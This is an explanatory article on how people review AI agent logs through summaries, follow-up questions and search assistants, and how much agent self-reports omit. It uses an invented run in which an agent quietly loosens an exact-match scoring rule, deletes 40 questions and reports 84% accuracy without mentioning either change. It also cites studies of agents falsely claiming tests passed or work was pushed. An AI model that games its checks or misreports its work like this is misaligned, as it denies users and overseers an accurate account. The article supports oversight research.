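# Questioning AI agent logs interactively: follow-up questions, reworded queries and assistants that search the raw record

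## What an agent's log contains and how a person can question it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and uses the results to choose what to do next. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, distinguishes agents, which determine for themselves how to accomplish a task, from chatbots, which respond to a user's queries turn by turn. The model is surrounded by ordinary software called the scaffold, which feeds it text, carries out the actions it requests and records everything that passes between them. This record is the log, which papers also call a trace, a trajectory or a transcript.

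The reviewer, the person who checks an agent's work, can rarely read the whole log and so tends to start from a summary. Recent tools also let the reviewer ask a question, reword it after seeing the answer, and have a second language model search the log. How much the reviewer can learn this way depends first on what the log contains.

### What a log records

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes the agent's loop as a four-part cycle. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, the model responds, the scaffold runs the tool that the response calls for (such as a file editor or a command line), and the tool returns its output. The cycle then repeats with this output added to what the model reads. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) counts one model response plus the environment's reply as one step, and defines the trajectory as all the messages from all the steps in chronological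 order. In the agent software that *L3M* (2026) presents, the log is append-only, so new records go at the end and old ones don't change. Each record has a number and a timestamp, and the first record is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task.

In this invented example, a person asks an agent to measure how accurately a language model answers 540 questions, and to count an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The agent works for 300 steps and leaves a log of 300,000 tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) Here are eight entries from that log.

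| Place | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Instructions | The request: accuracy on 540 questions, by exact match |
| Step 211 | Tool result | Scores so far; "12 kilometres" counts as wrong because the reference is "12 km" |
| Step 212 | Visible reasoning | One line: the scorer is too strict |
| Step 212 | Tool call | An edit to the scoring script: an answer now passes if it is similar enough to the reference |
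| Step 212 | Tool result | Confirmation that the file has changed |
| Step 240 | Tool call | A shell command that deletes every record with an empty field |
| Step 240 | Tool result | 540 rows read, 500 rows written |
| Step 300 | Final message | "Accuracy 84%" |

The reviewer needs the opening entry to judge everything after it, because it establishes what the person wanted. The output at step 211 shows the difficulty the agent ran into. At step 212, the agent states its motive in the reasoning, and the tool call shows the exact change to the code. Step 240 contains only a command and two numbers, with no reasoning, so a reader has to subtract one number from the other to notice that 40 questions are gone. The agent mentions neither change in its final message.

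Both changes affect the result. The agent marked 420 of the remaining 500 answers as right, or 84%. If the 40 deleted questions had stayed in and counted as wrong, the score would have been 77.8%, and some of the 420 would fail an exact match. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same two changes, a switch from exact match to semantic similarity and the removal of incomplete records, as examples of decisions that may be reasonable but still call for the user's judgment. In a similar real case, one of the twelve researchers and engineers interviewed for *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discovered by accident that an agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000.

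The agent writes its own plans, commentary and final report, but the scaffold records the tool calls as they happen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) base their measurements on this difference in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. Tool calls and their results are therefore better evidence of what happened, though the log often contains little about why. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish, and a little over 6,600 of them contain reasoning. In an earlier release of the same collection, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning entries in 11.5% of sessions. The entries had a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that the software had stored a summary of the reasoning instead of the original.

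### How long logs are

The sessions Baumann and colleagues studied contain 2 million tool calls and 11.6 million logged events, or roughly 110 calls and 640 events per session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. A subagent is a helper that can have its own transcript, so a reviewer may need to read several logs for one session.

Most token counts come from runs that researchers set up themselves. *Interlock* (2026) reports a median of about 74,000 tokens and 40 tool calls over 32,370 runs, with one run in twenty exceeding 171,000 tokens. Research agents leave longer logs. Of the 1,170 in *IdeaTrail* (2026), 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens, and the longest reaches 255,865. Transluce, an organisation that builds software for reading logs, says a single transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one of the longest runs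 of *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the agent took more than 1,000 steps. The invented run is long by these standards, but not extreme.

Much larger figures usually count the tokens a model used, not the tokens in its log. The model rereads the conversation so far at each step, so the same text is counted repeatedly. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports that one of its own runs used 0.8 million new tokens and 34.8 million tokens of old context that the model read again.

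Even a log of 300,000 tokens is about 225,000 words, which would take fifteen hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of it is code and raw output, which people read more slowly. Suh and colleagues interviewed people who typically ran agents for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Most of them then spent between half an hour and three hours working out what a run had done.

### Ways into a log

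Reading a log from the first entry to the last is the most reliable method, but also the least practical. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for some transcripts. For others, they suggest reading the beginning and the end, or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. In the invented run, reading only the beginning and the end would show the request and the 84% but miss both changes in between.

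Most reviewers therefore turn to a fixed summary, which is written before they ask any questions. A summary that the agent writes about its own work is called a self-report. Self-reports are short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from 5,450 self-reports, or just under four per report. The sessions averaged about 65 tool calls, and the reports referred to about one action in eleven.

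Ordinary log viewers also let a reviewer filter the log by type of entry or search it for a word. Filtering works if the reviewer guesses the type correctly. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the tool calls that Baumann and colleagues counted, and file edits 14%. Someone who filters the invented log for edits will find the new scoring rule but miss the deleted records, because the agent deleted them with a shell command. A keyword search can likewise miss entries if the reviewer guesses the wrong words. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which an agent had refused to go on. They found a few, but further reading turned up clear refusals in quite different words.

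Drill-down means moving from one part of a summary to the more detailed record behind it. In AgentStepper, Hutter and Pradel's debugging tool, a language model condenses each prompt, response, tool call and tool output into one sentence that emphasizes what has changed since the previous event. The reviewer can open the full message behind any sentence, which a fixed summary alone doesn't allow. But the reviewer still has to decide which messages to open, and a run of 300 steps with four messages each produces 1,200 sentences. The reviewer may skip an important one, such as "The agent edits the scoring script", because it looks routine.

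A follow-up question is one that the reviewer asks after seeing a summary or an earlier answer. The reviewer says what they want to know about without having to find it in the log. For example, they might ask how the agent decided whether an answer was right. A good reply connects the request in the opening entry to the edit at step 212, some 200 steps later. No single drill-down would show both.

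A question can also fail to find information that is in the log. Suppose the reviewer then asks whether the agent excluded any data, and the search finds nothing because the log contains "rows written" but not the word "excluded". The reviewer next asks how many questions went into the final score, and the answer is 500, although the request had 540. Rewording or narrowing a question after an empty, overly broad or irrelevant answer is called query reformulation. Here it reveals the discrepancy, provided that the reviewer doubts the first answer enough to ask again.

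In agentic search, the model does the rewording itself, choosing each query or passage based on what it has just read. Given only the reviewer's original question about excluded data, it might look up the final scoring command, see 500 rows, compare that with the 540 in the request, search for the last command that wrote to the data file, and arrive at step 240. Dubois and colleagues call the whole family of methods direct querying. In the simplest case, a person pastes a transcript into a chat window and asks why the agent failed. At the other end, a model with search tools explores a whole database of logs, and Transluce's Docent and the open-source library Inspect Scout are built for that scale.

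### Asking the agent and asking a separate reader

A reviewer can question the agent itself or another model that reads the agent's log. The replies are different kinds of evidence, even though the two exchanges look much the same on screen.

If the reviewer asks the agent, the question is added to the end of the conversation and the model writes another message in the same way it wrote the others. The reply is a new account by the party under review. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the agent's plan, commentary and closing summary all come from the process they describe, and they cite earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. If asked why it dropped 40 records, the invented agent may well reply that they were incomplete. That could be true, but the log at step 240 contains a command and no reason, and the reviewer cannot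 tell from the reply whether the agent had this reason before the deletion or produced it only when asked.

It is still worth asking the agent, because it has the task in context and can correct mistakes, for instance by rescoring all 540 answers with exact match. But it may see less than the log contains. In the design of *L3M*, some records, such as the software's bookkeeping of calls and token counts, stay in the log and never reach the model.

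A search assistant is a language model, separate from the agent under review, that answers questions by looking things up in the log. Its answer is an interpretation of the log, and the reviewer can check it against the original entries. If the assistant cites steps 212 and 240, for example, the reviewer can open both. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures how an agent's reports differ from the record of its execution by comparing how well a reader can answer questions about the state of the task from each.

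The assistant and the agent are not fully separate. A log includes the agent's own words, so an assistant that offers the line "the scorer is too strict" as the explanation for step 212 is repeating the agent's self-report. The assistant may also be the same model as the agent. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an investigation of misbehaving agents in which the investigators relied on one of the models involved. They found it unreliable for the purpose, but still judged that manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

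A person questioning a log also has to know what to ask. Suh and colleagues argue that follow-up questions help people who already know what they want to retrieve, whereas someone returning to a finished run must first find out which decisions deserve attention. The reviewer of the invented run has only one figure, 84%, and can't tell from it that the scoring rule changed or that records are missing, although every log entry is still available to search. Does questioning the log recover what the summary lost, and how much effort does it take?

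## What a fixed summary leaves out

What questioning can recover depends on what the summary lost. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made the largest measurement of that loss, comparing self-reports with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. Most of the sessions were with Claude Code.

### The plan, the log and the self-report

The comparison uses three records of each session. The plan is whatever the agent said it would do, in prose or in a task list. The log here is only the sequence of tool calls, and the self-report is the agent's final message. A language model split the plans into single steps and the self-reports into single claims. Software then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into the same six types of action: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising the work, and everything else.

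Omission is the share of the agent's actions that the self-report doesn't refer to:

Omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matches ÷ all actions in the log)

A claim matches an action if it names the same file or command. When such rules couldn't settle a case, a language model classified it. A manual check found the model's classifications lenient towards the agent, so the true omission rate may be somewhat higher.

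Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model the self-report alone and asked it to list the types of action that the text implied, without adding steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. They scored the list by how well its counts of each type agreed with the log:

F1 = 2 × (actions in both the list and the log) ÷ (actions in the list + actions in the log)

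A score of 1 means that the two agree completely.

Mean omission was 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, so self-reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Mean recoverability was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the action log, and the median was 0.143.

A reviewer can't tell from the thinness of a report that something went wrong in the session. The study took it as a sign of trouble when the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. According to the abstract, neither omission nor recoverability depended on this, but the detailed results show that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in the corrected sessions, a real but very small difference. For recoverability, the paper reports only that it had no relation to how far the agent strayed from its plan.

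### Drift towards the plan

The third measure, repair, shows whether a self-report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of action types that appears in both records in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps:

Repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33. A negative value would mean the report was closer to the log than to the plan.

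Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was exactly zero and repair was positive in 38.7%, so self-reports had no general tendency to follow the plan. But repair tended to rise with divergence, the share of the plan that doesn't appear in the log in the planned order. The median report was closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, while reports were closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it. The correlation between divergence and repair was 0.55, and it hardly changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allowed for the lengths of the three records.

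However, part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out the whole plan in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence multiplied by plan length and divided by report length. This limit rises as the agent departs from its plan, whatever it writes afterwards. A stricter test would pair each session with a report from another session and measure how much of the correlation remained.

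Individual cases are easier to interpret. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files for text. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a command that only lists them. Both agents claimed to have taken the step that normally comes last. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent, and their data can't show why agents do this.

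### Omission by count and by importance

Much of the 91% omission rate arises because the reports are short relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims, and each claim can match only one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most 6.8% of 59 actions, even if one of them correctly says "updated all seven files". Recoverability has a similar limit, since a reader who lists four actions, all correct, scores only 0.127 against a log of 59.

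Both measures also count every action equally, although readers rarely care about an agent's routine file reads and repeated searches. Suppose the agent in the previous section's invented run, which made about 300 tool calls, reports that it loaded the questions, ran the model, scored the answers and saved the results. Those four claims give an omission of 98.7%. Now suppose it reports instead that it relaxed the scoring rule and deleted 40 questions. This report is more useful, but it makes only two claims, so its omission is higher, at 99.3%.

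A rough correction would be to look only at actions that are hard to undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 such commands, or 0.3% of all tool calls. These include recursive deletions and forced pushes, which can overwrite other people's work. The study doesn't report how many of these commands the agents disclosed, though that would be more useful to a reviewer than the overall rate.

A full measure of what a report leaves out would give each fact in the log a weight, then divide the weight of the facts the report fails to convey by the total. Whoever sets the weights would need to know the user's request but not have seen the report. In the invented run, deleting 40 records matters because the user asked about 540 questions, but the same command could be harmless in another run. A fact would count as conveyed only if a reader could answer a question about it, since a passing mention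 may not be enough.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* comes closest to such a measure. In each of 37 tasks, an agent received four instructions in turn: investigate a bug, fix it, test the fix and assess the remaining risk. A language model extracted facts from the log and rated each from 1 (trivial) to 3 (its absence could change the user's instructions or judgment). It dropped the trivial facts and wrote questions about a sample of the rest. A model with the full log scored 92.7% on the 4,799 valid questions. It scored 52.0% with only the agent's reports from every stage so far, and 23.9% with only the latest report.

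Two models also judged separately which of 200 sampled questions would help a supervisor. On the 125 that both labeled relevant, the scores were 55.3% using the reports and 91.4% using the full log. By this measure, someone who reads every report still misses a little under half of what matters, though that is far less than the omission rate suggests.

The ratings are the weak point, because a model assigned them and nobody checked them against the decisions of real supervisors. For example, the model gave a 3 to two facts that differ in importance. In one task, the agent realised that its fix could cause a server error for some users after a password change, but its reports didn't convey this, though most supervisors would want to know it. In another, the agent temporarily reverted its own changes to test the original code, but the command failed before any test ran. The agent restored the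 files, tried again successfully and reported only the final result, and few supervisors would miss the detail about the failed attempt.

Each fact's weight could instead depend on what a reviewer does after learning it. In a simulation from the same paper, a model acting as supervisor wrote the agent's next instructions. Giving the model a fact that the reports had not conveyed changed those instructions 18.9 percentage points more often than giving it a fact it already had. It is less clear that the new instructions used the added fact, and the simulation included no human reviewers.

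### Four kinds of loss

For a reviewer with access to the log, it also matters where the missing information is. A summary of the invented run could lose information in four ways:

| Kind of loss | Example | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | The agent doesn't mention the new scoring rule | The edit at step 212 |
| Blurred by grouping | "Cleaned the data" covers the deletion of 40 questions | The command and row counts at step 240 |
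| Misreported | "Scored all 540 questions" | The row counts at step 240 |
| Never logged | Which 40 questions the agent deleted, if no command printed them | Outside the log, perhaps in a backup of the data file |

A reviewer can recover the first three by questioning the log about them, provided that the search finds the right entry, but can't recover the fourth however they word the question.

Agents may report facts too vaguely more often than they omit them entirely. Two people examined 195 facts from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* that readers of the reports had failed to recover. By one person's labels, 55% of the shortfall came from facts the agent had mentioned without enough detail and 42% from facts it had not mentioned at all. By the other's, the shares were 59% and 34%. In one case, the agent mentioned a test with a fake database program but not the two scripts it had written,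 which tested different things. Adding another brief mention to reports of this kind didn't help readers. Adding evidence from the log raised scores by 19 percentage points, although the researchers knew the correct answers when they selected that evidence.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for agents that use a web browser. A list of steps detailed enough to reveal errors is too long to read comfortably, but a summary of the overall process can hide mistakes in how the agent carried it out.

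Misreporting is also frequent. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the preceding logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. The sample comes from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of misalignment episodes.

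These false claims often accompany real work. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. In another, the agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14. The directory held ten files, the original six and four new ones.

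The evidence against such a claim is usually in the log, and a model can find much of it. Yang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra search the logs and asked it only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of the unfaithful claims that human annotators had identified. When the instructions were built around the known patterns of misreporting, the same model flagged 87.0%. The reviewer's instructions can therefore make a large difference, even with the same log and model.

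The fourth kind of loss is harder to notice, because the log can look complete. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used an agent to order a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. A search assistant could have found the log entry, cited it accurately and still given the wrong answer. The software also saved screenshots at intervals, and one showing the cart might have revealed the error. Without such a screenshot, the participant could only have found the error by opening the cart.

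Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, about one in seven, the available records didn't establish the state of the work well enough to show exactly what was wrong with the claim.

### When the reasoning in the log is itself a summary

Reasoning is the part of a log most likely to be incomplete. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four access tiers, ordered by how close each is to the model's computation:

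- Tier I is the internal computation itself, which researchers study by measuring and altering activity inside the model.
- Tier II is the raw reasoning, the text that the model generates before it answers.
- Tier III is a processed version of that text, such as a provider's summary.
- Tier IV is the explanation that the user sees in an interface or report.

A self-report belongs to Tier IV. A reviewer who opens the log to read the reasoning behind it might expect Tier II but will often get Tier III. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit it unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with the raw text hidden and a summary available on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes optional summaries of the model's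 raw thoughts. The very short reasoning entries in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions are consistent with this practice.

Li and colleagues argue that a summary can remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the invented run, the log's one line of reasoning for changing the scoring script is that the scorer is too strict. The original might have continued, "but the user asked for exact match". A reviewer would then know that the agent noticed the conflict and went ahead anyway. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often summaries omit such details, because their experiments cover only Tiers I and II. Those experiments also give a reason to be cautious about raw reasoning. When a misleading hint from a supposed expert changed a model's answers, the hint usually appeared in the reasoning, but seven attempts to trace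 its effect inside the model failed to locate a specific mechanism.

Leaving out an agent's reasoning may lose little when the question is what the agent did. When *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* removed all reasoning from the full log, the score fell only from 92.7% to 89.0%, because tool calls and their results contained most of the answers. The score is weaker evidence about motives, since it depends mainly on other things. Decisions and rejected options together made up only about 7% of what readers of the reports missed.

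A Claude agent's log may contain its full reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic returns the encrypted reasoning so that the developer's software can send it back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers then decrypt it for the model. A separate search assistant can't read it. The agent may therefore still have access to its original reasons when a reviewer asks about them, but several newer Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning.

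## Follow-up questions and the details nobody thinks to ask about

The writer of a fixed summary has to guess which details the reader will need. A question removes much of that guesswork because the reviewer names the subject. In the invented run, a writer with room for four points might well leave out how the agent treated answers such as "12 kilometres". A reviewer who asks what counted as a right answer gets that detail without having to read about anything else.

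### What twenty lines can reach

Suppose that software describes each of the run's 300 steps in one line and that the reviewer has time to read 20 lines. A fixed summary of that length covers only 20 steps, which its writer has already chosen. With drill-down, the software arranges the steps in 7 groups and divides each into 7 smaller groups of about 6 steps. The reviewer reads 7 labels and picks a group, reads 7 more and picks a smaller group, then reads about 6 lines on single steps. This way, three choices and about 20 lines of reading are enough to reach any step in the run, though the software has to prepare 356 lines (7 + 49 + 300).

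The advantage grows with the length of the log. A run of 3,000 steps needs only one more level and about 30 lines of reading, while a 20-line summary would cover one step in 150. Furnas (1997), in *Effective View Navigation*, gives the general rule that the number of moves needed to get from one end to the other rises in proportion to length in a scrolling list, but only with the logarithm of length in a balanced tree. Furnas also describes attaching a tree to a list while keeping the list's order, which is how grouping the steps of a log works.

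All of this assumes that each label shows what lies beneath it. For Furnas, a label has to describe everything the reader can reach through it, not only the next screen. If no visible label hints at the target, the reader can't tell which one to open. In the invented run, the deletion at step 240 falls in the sixth of the seven groups, which covers about 43 steps. A one-line label for that group might be "Computes and saves the final scores". The label is accurate, but it gives a reviewer who wonders about missing questions no particular reason to open the group. Labels work better in a biological classification, where a cat is a mammal and a mammal is a vertebrate. Neighbouring steps in a log may have little in common beyond happening one after the other.

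Mistakes also compound from level to level. A reviewer who picks the right group 99% of the time at each of three levels reaches the right step 97% of the time, but at 80% per level, that falls to 51%. Miller and Remington (2004), in *Modeling Information Navigation*, cite a menu experiment with clear labels in which people chose wrongly less than 1% of the time, and a web experiment by Larson and Czerwinski in which they often had to turn back. The web experiment compared three ways of arranging 512 pages, and people took longer with three levels of eight links than with two levels of 16 and 32. But a medium arrangement beat the broadest and shallowest one, according to the abstract of Larson and Czerwinski's paper on the experiment, *Web Page Design* (1998).

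Miller and Remington then simulated a user who follows any link that looks promising enough, and found that the best arrangement depended on the quality of the labels. If the 300-step log were split into 17 groups of 18 steps, the reviewer would read 35 lines but make only two choices. With labels that lead the reviewer the right way 80% of the time, that raises the chance of reaching the right step from 51% to 64%. So when labels are vague, it helps to reduce the number of choices, even if the reviewer has to read more lines.

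A reviewer can bypass the labels by asking a question, because a search can match it against the text of the step itself. Furnas suggests using a query to get near the right place and navigating from there. The query depends on the reviewer finding words that match the text.

### Rewording the question and changing it

Searches often fail because the searcher and the writer use different words for the same thing. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of how people find documents, call this vocabulary mismatch. The reviewer who asks about "excluded" data when the log contains "rows written" has this problem. The usual remedy is query reformulation, a term that covers two distinct activities.

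In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) argues that what people want often changes as they search. Each thing they read gives them new ideas about what to look for, and they collect the answer in pieces from many places. Bates calls this berrypicking, because berries are scattered over the bushes and must be picked one at a time. In the standard model at the time, a person had one need, expressed it in one query and received one set of results. Gerard Salton, a pioneer of the field, had added feedback, so that the system improved the query after the user judged the first results, but the need itself stayed fixed.

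A reviewer of the invented run might begin by asking how the agent scored the answers. The reply includes an edit at step 212, so the reviewer asks what else the agent changed after that point. One of the changes is to the results file, so the reviewer then asks how many rows the file held before and after. The reviewer could not have written that third question at the start. Neither a better first query nor a longer summary would have replaced these questions, unless the summary's writer had foreseen where the first answer would lead.

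Whether a reviewer can tell that a search is complete depends on the kind of search. In a known-item search, the reviewer looks for something they know exists, such as the last test run before the final message, and stops when they find it. *Evaluating Interactive Summarization* (Shapira, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2020) takes the term "exploratory search" from the information scientist Gary Marchionini. It means navigating a large body of material and picking up information as the need arises. A reviewer who asks "Did the agent do anything I would have objected to?" is doing this kind of search, and nothing in the results shows that it is complete.

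Some of the techniques Bates collected from library research don't require search terms. Scholars follow footnotes back to earlier work, look up later work that cites a source, scan the shelf around a useful book, or read a central journal straight through, which misses nothing relevant in that journal. A reviewer of a log can similarly start from the final score, list every command that touched the file behind it, and read them all. This leads to step 240 even if the reviewer never thought of the word "delete".

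### How much searchers think they have found

People are poor judges of how complete their own searches are. In the classic study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested IBM's search software on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for a large corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 information requests, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers judged the results and sent the paralegals back for more as often as they liked. A request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, the share the lawyers said they needed to defend the case.

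To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection where they expected relevant documents. The lawyers judged these without knowing that their own searches had not produced them. For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured in this way, the results were:

| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the relevant documents that the search found | 20% | 2.8% to 78.7% |
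| Precision: share of the found documents that were relevant | 79% | 19.6% to 100% |

The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but had found only about a fifth. That figure is a maximum, because the samples covered only part of the collection and the rest may have contained more relevant documents.

Much of the shortfall arose because the searchers and the people who wrote the documents used different words. For one request about an accident, the searches used that word. People who wrote critically about the event also called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used 3 key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that retrieved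 relevant documents. They followed one device through five names during more than 40 hours of searching, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

About 30% of the requests were substantially reworded, but their average recall was 23.9%, not significantly different from the rest. The lawyers also repeated five of the searches at the terminal themselves, without the paralegals as go-betweens. Their average recall was 15.2% against the paralegals' 10.7%, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance.

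Narrowing a search can make it more likely to miss relevant documents. When a first search returns thousands of documents, searchers naturally require a second word as well. In an example from Blair and Maron, the searcher thinks of the first word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For the second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If these events are independent, the chance of finding a given relevant document falls from 0.42 with the first word alone to about 0.13 with both.

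The lawyers didn't notice because they saw only what the searches had found, and four-fifths of that was relevant. They were also much better at recognising a document than at recalling one. In blind repeat tests, they judged the same documents with almost perfect consistency, but nobody could remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing.

A 1985 system matched exact words, so the 20% is a poor guide to how much a language model would find in a log today. Salton (1986) notes that most text-retrieval systems of the time let users add broader, narrower and related terms, and the lawyers' system had a thesaurus that could do so, so missing features don't fully explain the result. The more durable finding is that people who know a case well can't infer from good results that the results are complete. The point about euphemism also applies to agent logs, because an agent chooses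 its own words for what it did. "Cleaned the data" is a mild phrase for deleting 40 questions, just as "difficulty" is for an accident.

A reviewer may need only one entry to see that something is wrong, whereas the lawyers needed at least three-quarters of the relevant documents. If any of five entries would reveal an event, and a search has a 20% chance of finding each one independently of the others, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the event left only a single entry, as the deletion at step 240 nearly did, the chance is still 20%.

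### Measuring a summary that grows with each question

Few studies have measured how much information people gain as they question a summary. The most careful method comes from work on news articles. *Extending Multi-Document Summarization Evaluation to the Interactive Setting* (Shapira, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2021) treats a session as a summary that gets longer. The user first reads about 85 words on a set of 25 articles. Each query then adds two sentences from the articles, and everything shown so far counts as the current summary.

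After each answer, the method plots recall against the number of words the user has seen. Recall here is the share of the words in human-written reference summaries that also appear on the screen. The area under the resulting curve is greater if important material appears early. Measuring reading in words puts every session on the same scale, whereas counting questions would give a long answer the same weight as a short one.

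Eight crowd workers completed 153 sessions on 20 topics, using two systems. Shapira and colleagues compared the workers with two simulated users. One clicked the system's suggested queries in order. The other took its queries from the reference summaries, so it asked for the same content the method would score it on.

| Who asked | Area under the recall curve |
|---|---|
| Simulated user who clicked suggestions in order, first system | 72.5 |
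| People, first system | 73.8 |
| People, second system | 73.7 |
| Simulated user who knew what to look for, first system | 76.9 |

Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that people can steer such a system towards important content, but the effect is small. On the first system, people scored about 30% of the way between the two simulated users, and on a related score at fixed lengths the error ranges for people and for mindless clicking overlap. These people were also a select group. Of 231 workers who took a screening task, 48 passed, and the eight who did the final sessions had trained on practice topics. In an earlier trial with less careful selection, sincere but untrained workers scored 1.4% below the simulated clicker. They typed their own query 2.2% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the trained group.

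Users also had only a rough sense of how much useful information each answer added. Their ratings correlated with the measured gain at 0.36 on one system and 0.33 on the other.

The experiment didn't compare people who could ask questions with people who read a good fixed summary of the same length, so it can't show whether asking questions works better than summarising. The scoring would also favour the summary, because it gives credit for content that several writers thought important in advance, and writers wouldn't anticipate a surprising deletion in an otherwise routine run. A version for logs could keep the curve but replace the reference summaries with a weighted list of facts from the log, and have reviewers with and without questions read the same number of words.

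*Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019) tested a system that learned from which summaries users preferred, so they didn't have to word anything. After ten rounds, the seven users clearly favoured the result over a summary made without their input, on all three sets of documents. But they were judging text fitted to their own tastes, so their preference doesn't show that they learned anything they hadn't known to look for.

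### Does the reviewer have to know what to ask?

The simulated user who did best in Shapira and colleagues' comparison was the one who already knew the answers. That fits the main objection to questioning logs, which runs as follows:

1. A useful question needs a suspicion.
2. The suspicion comes from the summary.
3. The summary omits the decisive event.
4. So nobody asks about the decisive event, however well the search would have worked.

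The idea behind the first premise goes back to Plato's *Meno*, which Petrie (1981) draws on in *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning*. The dilemma is that people can't inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to inquire about. This leaves out the case where a person knows the question but not the answer. For example, a reviewer can ask how many questions went into the final score without suspecting that any are missing.

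A weaker version, that people who know less ask fewer questions, is more plausible. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, Miyake and Norman (1978) gave 60 students with no knowledge of computers either an easy or a hard manual for a text editor. Half of the students had first learned three commands in a similar editor. All of them read the manual in 30 short steps and asked their questions aloud, but nobody answered. The table shows how many concepts the average student asked about.

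| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Trained students | 5.9 | 15.3 |

The trained students asked less about easy material, presumably because they already understood it, and more about hard material. Both differences were statistically significant after Miyake and Norman corrected for how talkative each student had been in an earlier task. But in the uncorrected counts, the gap on the hard manual is no larger than chance would often produce. The novices still asked about a dozen concepts in a text that was too hard for them. The study also counted questions without judging whether the answers would have mattered, and one example asked what the editor's name stands for. A reviewer who doesn't know how scoring scripts work will probably have questions too, but may not ask the one about exact match.

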